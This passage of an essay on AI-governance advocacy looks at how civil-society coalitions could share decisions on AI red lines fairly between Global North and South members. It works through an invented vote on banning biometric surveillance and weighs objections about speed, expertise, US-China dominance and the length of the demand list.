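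The log would be the quickest measure to introduce. An entry might read: "Proposal to ban AI in border control, from a member in Latin America. Refused on 4 March, because the committee could not agree on a definition." After a year, anyone could see whether the coalition refused Southern proposals more often than Northern ones. The figures would need careful interpretation, since correcting a comma and adding a red line would each count as one proposal. Some groups would also be in danger if their own government learned what they had proposed. The discussion groups on 8 July had a rule against naming speakers, and the published report gives the substance of what people said without attribution. The log could also leave out names and give only the region each proposal came from.

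These measures all leave out people who don't belong to an NGO. A project called the Citizens' Track aims to support hundreds of community assemblies on AI and connect them to the next Dialogue. A coalition could put one or two questions a year to such assemblies, though waiting for their answers before every vote would hardly be practical.

### One decision under three procedures

In an imaginary example, a coalition is about to send governments a list of five red lines: help with weapons of mass destruction, AI that escapes human control, large cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and mass manipulation. A digital rights group in Nairobi proposes a sixth, a ban on biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical traits.

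The coalition and its votes are invented, but both sides could draw on real arguments. The Nairobi group could point to the five coalitions' read-out, which places biometric mass surveillance beside chemical and nuclear threats and cites two Human Rights Council resolutions. Its opponents could cite *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) by Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore. He thinks the main gap is the lack of red lines against AI that nobody can control or contain. For problems such as bias, he considers existing human rights and product liability law enough if governments apply it. A Northern member could say the same about surveillance, and add that governments that already use facial recognition might reject the whole list.

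With an open letter, the secretariat sends the Nairobi group the final text ten days before the launch. The group replies with its proposal, and the secretariat politely answers that the wording is closed, so the group can only sign or stay away. It signs because it agrees with the five points in the letter, and the public never learns that it wanted a sixth. This procedure is quick and costs almost nothing. But the group could have changed the outcome only by persuading many others to withhold their names too, and ten days is little time to do that.

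With **an advisory council**, the secretariat consults twelve advisers, half of them Southern, but the director alone decides. After a month, nine advisers recommend the ban. She refuses because she hopes that a government with a large facial recognition programme will sponsor the list at the UN. Her reason is respectable, and the advisers may have made her think harder. If the coalition keeps a public log, she also has to state her reason, and the Nairobi group can dispute it.

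A coalition could share decisions through a committee that needs majorities from both its Northern and Southern members. Suppose the committee has eight Northern and four Southern members. Each red line, and then the whole list, needs at least five Northern and three Southern votes. The Nairobi group, which holds one of the Southern seats, proposes a ban on all police use of facial recognition. All four Southern members and three Northern members vote for it, so it fails by two Northern votes. Two Southern members then say they will vote against the list unless it deals with surveillance, and a third says she will join them.

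Now the Northern members have a reason to negotiate. Three weeks later, someone proposes a narrower ban, only on identifying everyone who passes through a public place. Police could still compare a suspect's photograph with a database after a crime. Five Northern and three Southern members accept this, and the coalition publishes the list, with six red lines, eight weeks after the first proposal. The Nairobi group votes against the narrower wording because it thinks police will abuse the exception, and publishes a reservation.

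So even under this rule, the group that made the proposal got a compromise it could influence and a public record of its objection, but not what it wanted. The compromise also resembles what some participants said in Geneva on 8 July, that the scale of a practice such as surveillance can make it unacceptable. But somebody will have to decide how many faces a camera may scan before the surveillance counts as mass surveillance.

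The committee could easily have agreed on less. If two Southern members had thought cameras made their cities safer, the ban would have failed in the Southern group even with all eight Northern votes. If neither side had given way, the coalition might have had no list by its deadline.

### AI moves too fast

A coalition that takes eight weeks to agree on a response can be too late to join an argument about AI. In September 2026, for example, several heads of AI companies called for slower development, and within days Donald Trump described the idea that AI might destroy humanity as "a HOAX" (Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*). Participants at the Geneva meeting also called speed the critical challenge for any permanent international body on AI.

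But a coalition rarely writes its main demands in a hurry. The Global Call for AI Red Lines took about seven months from first draft to launch, long enough for an eight-week negotiation. The five coalitions were much quicker. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American organisation that belongs to several of them, had posted the joint text by 27 July, less than three weeks after the Dialogue ended (*Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026).

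That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the coalitions could include nearly everyone's points, and choosing five demands and dropping twenty takes longer. Sharing decisions therefore does take time, which is best spent on the texts that last. The secretariat could respond to news the same day if it stays within what members have agreed. The committee could vote on a new position within 72 hours, and the result would lapse after a month unless members confirmed it. Silence should not count as consent in such a vote.

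The slowest part of the process is national lawmaking. Participants in Geneva pointed out that governments have to carry out most international rules through national law. A Southern member that has spent eight weeks on a text and can defend it before its own parliament may save time later, although nobody has measured this for AI campaigns.

### The experts are mostly in the North

One objection is that giving half the decisions to people who have never tested an advanced model would produce bad red lines. AI research and infrastructure are concentrated in a few countries. Okolo and Raji report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and that it and China together hold about 84 per cent of AI patents. Companies produced 55 per cent of notable AI models. The discussion group on safety in Geneva said that Western countries dominate the official institutes that test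 AI, and that most other countries lack the skills and resources to take part.

The objection has some force for some red lines. If the coalition has to define when an AI system can copy itself without permission, a member without access to such systems must largely trust the members that have it. Goodwill and voting rules will not change that. The coalition could pay for a technical adviser whom the Southern members choose and who answers to them. With the adviser's help, the Southern members could at least question what the Northern experts tell them.

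Patents and data centres, however, measure who can build AI, and most Northern campaigners can't build it either. For biometric surveillance, the useful experts are lawyers and people who have watched the police use cameras, and many of them live in the South. Some technical knowledge is also local. At the Geneva meeting, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI said that people can get round a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. A safety test in English would miss this. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, describes a related concern that the shared tests used by the international network of safety institutes may not reflect linguistic and cultural differences.

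Southern capacity may also grow. At the Barbados summit in November, Guterres said that a UN-supported AI skills network now had 27 centres in five regions and that he had proposed a global fund for the same purpose (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). But if a coalition waits for Southern capacity to grow before sharing decisions, it will have finished its main texts by then.

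### Only the United States and China matter

A sceptic could object that if a deal between Washington and Beijing is what counts, a coalition should perhaps spend its time on that rather than on a committee vote about cameras in Nairobi. A few companies in a few countries control the most advanced AI, which Chesterman calls the greatest barrier to coordinated action. He also observes that in talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to deploy them have tended to be the least willing to commit themselves. Guterres said in September that the countries with the most advanced AI should contact each other and agree on some common guardrails.

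The usual reply is that Southern states have the votes at the UN General Assembly. A majority there can state what most governments consider unacceptable and create institutions, as it did in 2025 when it set up the Global Dialogue and an international scientific panel on AI. It can also start treaty negotiations without the consent of the most powerful states. This matters because the main UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus and have moved slowly since 2017. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* discusses a recent setback in the effort to reach a binding treaty on these weapons.

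A majority of states cannot make the United States or China obey, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations and a treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2017 a large majority of states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Assembly also has no authority over companies. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their own laws on digital technology comply with human rights, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

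Southern states also don't all vote the same way. Most Southern governments supported the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, but India voted against it. A coalition doesn't gain a government's vote by giving an NGO from that country a seat on its steering committee. At best, the NGO knows which official to see and what that official will object to.

A coalition needs different states for different red lines. It needs the United States to stop a company in California from building an AI system that nobody can switch off. But mass facial recognition in Nairobi is a matter for Kenya, whose parliament could ban the practice without US agreement. Participants in Geneva suggested two ways to help governments act on their own: a model law for countries short of legal drafters, and conditions on what public bodies may buy.

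Chesterman thinks perhaps the best argument for involving more states is effectiveness, because companies and criminals can move to wherever the rules are weakest. That argument becomes stronger as more countries gain the ability to run dangerous systems. For now, a coalition working only on a US-Chinese agreement has little practical need for Southern votes, but it would still need Southern consent to say that it speaks for the world.

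### A longer list weakens the demand

The five coalitions' read-out covers so many subjects that a minister with ten minutes could not tell what the coalitions want most. Besides its red lines, it covers critical minerals, data ownership, children's education, labels for AI-generated images, gender assessments, legal liability and nine requests about how to run the next meeting. A campaign that tried to turn all this into one demand would probably not win a treaty.

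Some of the people involved seem to agree. In Geneva, the group on safety proposed a minimum set of prohibitions that states could sign within a year, and gave child sexual abuse material as an example. Southern participation therefore need not produce a long list, and a committee that shares decisions can still refuse proposals. It could limit itself to six red lines, so that anyone who wants to add one has to name one to remove. Members could publish their other demands under their own names.

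A short list can also fail if it leaves out what poorer countries care about. Goldberg notes that governments in richer and poorer countries differ sharply over what makes AI dangerous. If the list deals only with the fears of AI researchers in California, a minister in Accra may not see what her country gains by supporting it. According to IISD (2026), a think tank on sustainable development, Guterres included both kinds of concern in his four priorities for the Dialogue, which were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A campaign could similarly pair its prohibitions with one request that poorer states value, such as money for testing AI in their own languages.

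No AI campaign has tried both versions, so it is uncertain whether the extra demand would gain more votes than it loses. The coalition could find out with little effort by showing officials from a dozen countries one list with the demand and one without it. A demand that loses a key government's support and brings in nobody new would be hard to defend, whoever proposed it.

### Southern groups may want their own coalitions

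Many Southern organisations have already responded to the offer of a seat by forming networks that set their own agendas, such as the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global South Alliance and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Okolo and Raji recommend regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, and working groups with real power to decide. An organisation with a few employees may reasonably prefer to spend its time in bodies like these, since a seat in a Northern coalition could mean monthly calls about somebody else's priorities.

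A Northern coalition should accept such a refusal and not look for a more willing organisation to take the seat. It can still cooperate, as the five coalitions did when they wrote one text together but kept their own names and members. The two Southern networks also published their separate statement. In an arrangement like this, each network can refuse a joint text and still have its own, so it doesn't need a blocking rule inside another group's committee, and the Northern side has to negotiate with it as an organisation.

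Separate coalitions have drawbacks too. Members have to attend each coalition's meetings, and an organisation like Derechos Digitales already belongs to several. Governments can also pick the coalition whose demands suit them and ignore the rest. The read-out doesn't list its drafters or any disagreements, so readers can't tell whether the five coalitions had equal influence over it. If the coalitions write another after the New York Dialogue, they could publish a log of what each proposed, as MAP-AI's organisers have asked governments to do.
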